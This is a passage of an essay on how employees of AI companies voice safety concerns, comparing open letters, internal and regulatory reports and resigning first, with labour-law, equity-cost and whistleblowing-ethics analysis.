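The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports the responses of Google and Meta.

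*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it would be misleading to call the letter a staff protest. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The companies also had very little to lose, since the signers were asking for government action that would bind competitors equally.

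Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Some may have worried about their employer, especially at Google and Meta, and others about abuse from strangers or questions from a future employer. But people evidently thought this letter much safer to sign than *A Right to Warn*, which made demands of the companies themselves. All but one of the current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously.

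A letter that more than a thousand people can sign has to be fairly mild, and this one doesn't mention extinction. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He accused the signers of "softpedaling". thezvi partly agreed but thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risk.

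Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race". Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for misaligned AI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A ban would end OpenAI's main business, so Carroll's comment is better evidence than the letter that the company tolerates public dissent from its staff.

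### Project Maven

In 2018, Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google since 2006, wrote a petition asking the company to give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google was supplying some of the technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the petition by April, and about 4,000 eventually did. Around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

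Google very probably dropped the customer because of the petition, since it had hoped for far more work from that customer and had no other obvious reason to leave. But most people outside Google had learned of its role only that March, when Gizmodo reported it, citing a few anonymous sources. That disclosure allowed thousands of others to object openly.

Similar campaigns since then have been less successful. Early in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand signers. OpenAI then made an agreement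 with the Pentagon that it said ruled out both uses. Google signed its own contract in April, despite another petition from more than 600 employees.

By then, a company stood to lose more by refusing. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for turning down the same terms, whereas Google had given up Maven without much trouble. Staff seem to have some influence when many of them object, but not enough to make a company accept a large loss.

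#### The organisers' complaints

In November 2018, Whittaker helped organise a walkout by more than 20,000 Google employees over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. The following April, she and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that Google was retaliating against them. Whittaker said the company had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded. Stapleton said managers had told her she would be demoted. Google denied retaliating, and both women left within a few months.

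No court ruled on their complaints, and Whittaker's can't be tied to Maven in particular, because by then she had also campaigned against a member of Google's new AI ethics council, which the company had just scrapped. Still, the thousands who had only signed or walked out do not seem to have faced similar treatment on a large scale. An organiser is easier to single out, and a company can wait until the publicity has died down before acting.

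### Why numbers help

A company can replace one fired critic more easily than hundreds. If OpenAI had fired everyone who signed the July letter, it would have lost at least 330 people, including its chief scientist, and many of them would have joined competitors within weeks.

Having more signers also reduces the risk to each person. Suppose a company decides to punish five signers to deter others. If it chose them at random, each signer's chance of being punished would be 50% with ten signers and about 1.5% with 330. In practice the company wouldn't choose at random, so the organisers and anyone it already wanted to dismiss would be in more danger than these figures suggest. Publishing all the names at once, as the organisers of the July letter did, also helps because nobody has to be the only name on the list.

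But a large group can make retaliation harder to prove. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had signed the July letter. Hundreds of colleagues who also signed it kept their jobs, so her signature is unlikely to have been the reason. But a company that did secretly retaliate against a signer could defend itself by pointing to all the others it had left alone.

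Acting as a group protects employees less when they do more than sign an open letter. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Google said all of them had taken part in the disruption, while the organisers said some had only been watching.

### What labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together for their "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity, and it doesn't require a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the Supreme Court held that the company could not fire them for leaving. The Act can also protect a single employee who speaks for her colleagues or tries to get them to act, but usually not one who is only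 giving her own opinion.

The activity has to concern people's interests as employees. Researchers who jointly objected to a non-disparagement clause would probably qualify, because the clause is a condition of their work. Lobbying can count too. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union leaflet that discussed the minimum wage and a state labour law, so staff who asked Congress for better whistleblower protection would have a good case. But the Court said some causes are too remote from the workplace, and international control of AI may well be one of them.

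Criticising an employer's product is riskier than criticising working conditions. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), technicians in a contract dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty. A group of researchers fired for announcing that their company's model was dangerous could lose their case for the same reason. They would be safer if they tied the danger to their own working conditions, for example by saying that managers gave them three days for a test that needed three weeks.

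The Act doesn't cover supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy, so the best-known staff often have no protection under it. Amodei has none, and Marks may have none if he uses his own judgement to assign work to his team or discipline its members.

California law probably gives more protection to the people who signed the July letter. It bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, including by threatening to fire them, and asking the government for a policy is fairly clearly political. The rule has no exception for managers. It wouldn't let an employee reveal trade secrets to support her politics, though.

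### Permitted opinions and confidential facts

Hubinger gave a forecast, the July signers supported a policy, and Marks described what his colleagues believed. None of them disclosed a test result, an internal document or a launch that managers had approved over staff objections. They may have had nothing like that to disclose, but readers can't tell, because a confidentiality agreement would have kept them from mentioning it.

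Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan comes closest to inside information, since he is one of the people who would know. It was more useful than his forecast because a legislator who read it could ask the company what work it had done and what it would do if the problem remained unsolved. But he was describing an unsolved scientific problem that Anthropic discusses openly. If he had written that a particular unreleased model had failed a safety test and was about to launch, he would have revealed something the company had a strong reason to keep secret.

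A company's tolerance of opinions is little evidence of how it would treat someone who disclosed such a fact. A company that would let an employee publish a worrying test result and one that would fire her for it could both have endorsed the July letter, so outsiders couldn't use the endorsement to tell them apart. If a company punished even forecasts, though, staff could reasonably assume that it would punish disclosures too.

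OpenAI endorsed the letter in July and dismissed three safety staff in October. If its account of the dismissals is true, OpenAI lets staff voice opinions but punishes them for sharing information, as many companies would. The three say they mishandled nothing, and if they are right, OpenAI may be less tolerant than its endorsement suggested.

A current employee who published specific, damaging evidence and kept their job would be a better test. Shane Jones comes closest. He publicised his findings about Microsoft's image generator and stayed at the company, but the product was already on sale and anyone could type in the same prompts. Google fired Blake Lemoine after he published his conversations with a chatbot that the public could not yet use.

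## The argument for leaving first, premise by premise

Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage and Jacob Coxon gave different reasons for resigning, which together make a fairly strong case that a researcher who wants to warn the public should leave first. Hinton wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Brundage wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that claims about how fast AI is improving are often "dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

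Their case has four premises:

1. Employment restricts what a researcher can say, through approval rules, loyalty and fear.
2. Leaving removes most of this restriction.
3. A former employee is more credible, because she has no stake in the company.
4. By leaving she loses access, influence and some legal protection, but these are worth less than the freedom and credibility she gains.

### What employment stops people from saying

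Approval rules are the easiest restriction to document. Brundage left OpenAI partly over its limits on publication, though he had helped write several versions of them. He could no longer publish on all the topics that mattered to him, because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. Even board members had limited freedom. Meyer recalls that Sam Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

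Some researchers do predict catastrophe while employed at AI companies, though. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did so at Anthropic, and a third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. The restriction seems tighter on research papers that need approval and on accusations against the speaker's own employer.

Loyalty and fear are harder to observe. Beri and Baker studied 30 famous whistleblowers and found that fear of retaliation had discouraged 43–83% of them, social pressure 47–77%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report 40–83%. The ranges are wide because news reports and interviews often don't mention these barriers. All 30 people spoke up in the end, so the figures don't measure how many others kept quiet.

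Leaving removes the fear of dismissal and probably eases the social pressure, but it doesn't address the doubt that anyone will act. Two months after his resignation reached a huge audience, Coxon said at a Stanford University event that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind", as Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

### What still binds a former employee

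A confidentiality agreement still applies after the job ends. A former employee may also need a good reference or the company's permission to sell her vested shares, and she may have signed an exit agreement that limits what she can say.

Supporters of leaving first can reply that most people who resign in protest want to give an opinion, which doesn't require revealing secrets. Leaving frees a researcher to say that the industry is moving too fast, but not that a particular model failed a particular test, so it helps her least when she has something specific to report.

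References and shares matter less to some people. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he had little need for a reference from Anthropic. Rival companies have also hired several of OpenAI's critics. A company loses control over share sales once its shares trade publicly, and Nolan reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned.

A former employee can also become dependent on the company again. According to Meyer, Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept OpenAI's offers of funding and early access to models, because they "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". He was right to hesitate, because an outside researcher who needs a company's models for her work can lose access to them if she criticises the company, much as an employee can lose her job.

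### Whether people should believe her more

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which answered the suspicion that he was exaggerating to raise their value. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this also protects him from the charge of making millions from Anthropic while telling others not to. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his forecasts are accurate.

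How much credibility a researcher gains by leaving also depends on what she says. If an employee says that her company's AI could soon kill everyone, people may suspect her of advertising how powerful it is, and resigning helps to reduce that suspicion. If she says that the company skipped a safety test, she is risking the value of her own shares. Holding them then makes her more credible, so she has much less need to resign.

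#### Competitors, attention and grudges

People who leave often have a stake elsewhere. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. Jan Leike and John Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company. But someone who thinks OpenAI is careless and still wants to do safety research will probably look for a more careful employer, so joining a competitor is about as consistent with sincerity as with self-interest.

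Critics also suspect some of the researchers who left of seeking attention. Coxon began giving interviews on the day he posted. Mrinank Sharma, however, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he hadn't expected his resignation letter to spread and had only wanted to say goodbye before "a period of quiet". Wanting attention is weak evidence against someone trying to warn the public, because a warning has to be noticed to work.

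Reporters and employers can nearly always find some other motive. Meyer speculated that Brundage left partly because more senior recruits had taken over parts of his job, though Brundage had not said so. Every case Beri and Baker studied involved a report that had some effect, and they found signs of a grudge in at least a third of them, so a grudge is a poor reason to ignore a claim.

#### Documents

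A current insider may be able to show someone the evidence, whereas Coxon, as Forlini complained, offered no emails or screenshots.

A document can be much stronger evidence than a resignation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a safety test, and then a former employee says that it did. The reader believes she would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, through error or resentment. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now put the chance at 50%. If she gave up her shares, and the reader therefore halves the chance of a false accusation to 10%, the result is 67%. If an employee instead produces a test log that would turn up 80% of the time when the company had skipped the test, but only 2% of the time when it hadn't, the chance rises from 20% to 91%.

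The reply is that an employee can't safely publish the log either. She can give it to a regulator in confidence, but a former employee can often help nearly as much by telling the regulator which documents to ask for. Forlini also sees one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, since it may encourage other researchers who don't want to have to prove everything they say. That could be valuable, but the accusations would still need evidence.

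### What a researcher gives up by leaving

Inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. When Coxon accused OpenAI of recklessness in September 2026, he had been gone for at least four months. Eleven days before his accusation, according to Nolan, OpenAI had started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Coxon could describe how OpenAI's staff used to think, but he had no first-hand knowledge of how they were handling the new model.

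Brundage expected to lose some information by leaving and thought he could manage without it. In 2024 he saw no large gap between the models inside the companies and those on sale, and he thought public facts were enough to show that governments should hurry. His reasoning is weaker now that companies hold some models back over safety concerns. It still works for policy arguments, which can stay relevant for years, but less well for test results, which may be useful for only a few weeks.

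#### The replacement

If a worried researcher resigns, the company may hire someone less worried. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will do the research with more zeal. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than for what the other man does.

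Williams's point gives a researcher a reason to leave work she thinks is wrong, even if her departure changes nothing. It is most convincing for someone like Coxon, who helped build the models. A safety researcher's job is to make the models less dangerous, so she has less reason to feel that the work compromises her and more reason to worry about who would replace her.

Companies also can't replace everyone easily. At Stanford, Coxon said that the leading AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. This is a guess about executives' motives. If he is right, employees have some power because they could resign, but once they do, they can't use that threat to influence later launches.

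#### Allies and teams

Her departure also weakens the colleagues who agree with her. Fortune (2024) reported that when Leike resigned from OpenAI, he told the staff he believed they could change its culture, and added, "I am counting on you." He was asking them to do something he had not managed as head of a major safety team. OpenAI dissolved that team as he left, and dissolved Brundage's team five months later. The company may have wanted to reorganise both anyway, but a team leader who is thinking of resigning should consider that the company may dissolve her team if she leaves.

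A resignation can also embolden people who stay, as Coxon's apparently did at Anthropic. But colleagues willing to speak after a researcher leaves might also have been willing to sign something with her while she was there.

Some legal protection goes too, since California's SB 53 probably covers only current employees, although several other laws and bills extend to former staff.

Whether the freedom and credibility gained by leaving outweigh the influence lost depends mostly on the job. Coxon trained models and probably had little say over safety decisions to give up. The head of a safety team would give up much more. Brundage thought that outsiders could do some kinds of policy research better, but that this was less often true of safety and security work. He still recommended OpenAI to most people who could work there. Even Coxon told students with technical skills that they had about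 a year left to contribute something at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The cost in equity

The hypothetical researcher from the discussion of vesting is eighteen months into a four-year grant of $2 million in shares. The unvested part, U, is $1.25 million.

If she resigns in order to speak, she loses U for certain. If she speaks while employed, she loses it only if the company dismisses her, so her expected loss is r × U, where r is the probability of dismissal. Using Beri and Baker's retaliation rate of 57–67% as a rough value for r, her expected loss is $712,500 to $837,500. By leaving first, she would lose about $410,000 to $540,000 more on average.

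The exact rate hardly matters, because r × U is less than U unless she is certain to lose her job. If she has to choose today, she can't protect her equity by resigning. The case for leaving first therefore has to rest on the freedom and credibility she gains in exchange for the extra loss.

| Situation | Loss if she leaves first | Expected loss if she speaks from inside (r = 57%) | Expected loss if she speaks from inside (r = 67%) |
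|---|---|---|---|
| She acts now | $1,250,000 | $712,500 | $837,500 |
| She acts in a year | $750,000 | $427,500 | $502,500 |
| She acts once everything has vested | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She acts now, and dismissal would also cost her $1 million in future pay | $1,250,000 | $1,282,500 | $1,507,500 |

Waiting changes the result, because she can leave with the whole grant if she keeps quiet for another thirty months. Speaking from inside today would cost her more than $700,000 on average. But the company could launch several models in that time, and it may also give her new shares each year, so she would always have some left to lose. Most safety warnings can't be delayed that long, though someone whose warning can be would save a lot of money by waiting.

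Harm to her career can also reverse the result. If dismissal would reduce her future pay by C more than resigning and criticising the company would, speaking from inside costs r × (U + C) on average. Leaving first then costs less if C is greater than U × (1 − r) / r. With these figures, the threshold is about $943,000 if r is 57% and $616,000 if r is 67%. A few years of lower pay could easily cost an AI researcher that much.

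#### Why r is only a rough stand-in

The 57–67% figure includes harassment and other treatment that wouldn't cost her any shares. If r is instead the 20–30% rate of unjust dismissal, her expected loss from speaking inside falls to $250,000–$375,000, and the career harm would have to exceed about $2.9 million to $5 million before leaving became cheaper.

The dismissal rate is biased because it comes from famous cases in other industries. It could also be slightly too low for current employees, since a few of the whistleblowers may have already left their jobs when they first reported, and so could not have been dismissed.

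More importantly, r depends on what the researcher does, so no single rate can cover every case. For someone who posts a forecast that her chief executive mostly shares, r may be close to zero. For someone who emails a confidential test result to a newspaper, it may be close to 100%, and then speaking from inside saves her almost nothing.

She can also speak first and resign later if it goes badly. If she resigns first, she probably can't get the job back.

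### De George and Davis on when to report or resign

Money can't settle what she ought to do. Richard De George, in his textbook *Business Ethics*, set out five conditions for going public. He thought an employee may do so if the first three hold, and must do so if all five hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
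3. She has got nowhere with him and has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

On this view, a researcher who resigns at once makes her position worse, because she can no longer take her concerns up through the company's internal channels or collect more evidence. De George's conditions favour staying until she has done both. But taken literally, they can delay her too long, for example if she learns on Monday that a dangerous test will start on Thursday.

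Coxon gave the public no documents, so De George would probably not have thought him obliged to speak. That doesn't mean he was wrong to speak, because De George's conditions apply to people who accuse a company of something the public doesn't know.

Michael Davis criticised De George's approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm, and many speak only after it has happened, so preventing harm can't be the main reason they ought to speak. He instead based the duty on an employee's complicity in a serious wrong through her own work.

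Resigning quietly may not free a researcher from this duty, because the company keeps much of her past work. Methods that a pretraining researcher developed may go into the company's next model, and customers may trust a safety report she signed long after she has left. Davis did not go quite this far, but if complicity includes the continuing effects of past work, someone who no longer trusts her own report has a reason to say so publicly even after resigning.

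De George and Davis both require serious harm or wrongdoing, and researchers often disagree about whether their company is responsible for either. A researcher who is unsure, and whose colleagues still listen to her, can reasonably stay and keep arguing. If she has good evidence of a particular danger, she should report it, and she will usually be better placed to do so before she leaves. Resigning makes the most sense if her own work contributes to something she thinks is seriously wrong and she has failed to change it.

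### Leaving first compared with the alternatives

| Option | Concern it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice before anything else | Any concern that involves confidential facts, a contract or a visa | It can be expensive, and a lawyer may not understand the technical evidence |
| Internal report | A mistake or skipped step that a manager could quickly correct | It achieves little if the leaders already know and disagree |
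| Confidential report to a regulator | A specific danger or breach of the law, with evidence | The regulator may have no power over lawful conduct |
| Collective letter | A policy that many colleagues support | It has to be mild enough for them all to sign, and it can't include secrets |
| Leaving, then speaking | An objection to the company's whole direction | She can't easily reverse it, and her evidence stays confidential |

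Legal advice should usually come first because the other choices depend on it. A lawyer can tell a researcher whether a law covers her concern, what her contract forbids and which deadlines apply. Beri and Baker also recommend a public body that would help people work out whether they have reasonable grounds to report. A distressed researcher shouldn't have to interpret a confidentiality agreement alone. Beri and Baker had the impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to make good decisions, and they cite a study of 26 people who exposed wrongdoing by drug companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems.

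An internal report is the fastest way to correct a mistake, but a researcher who suspects that the company is breaking its own safety framework and doesn't trust her managers may do better to tell an outside reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025. These reviews check only whether a company follows its framework, so a researcher who thinks the framework itself is too weak would need to take her concern elsewhere. Brundage co-wrote the paper after he left OpenAI, and it is an example of work that someone can do from outside without revealing secrets.

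Employees can take evidence to a regulator or sign a collective letter without resigning. A regulator is the best recipient when a manager has ignored the evidence, such as a log showing that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. A collective letter is better for a request to the government. Coxon told Grayson that protests aimed at a company achieve less than organising at the national level, which is some reason to address the letter to legislators.

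People often use several of these in turn. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Most of the insiders first reported while they still worked there.

Leaving first suits someone like Hinton, who was close to retirement, had no accusation to make against his employer and wanted to talk about AI as a whole. Suppose a researcher in California has evidence of a failed safety test and also thinks her company should not be building such models at all. She could instead take legal advice and report the test to the attorney general while SB 53 still covers her, before resigning and criticising the company's direction in public. She could make her public argument without revealing her evidence, which the attorney general would already have.
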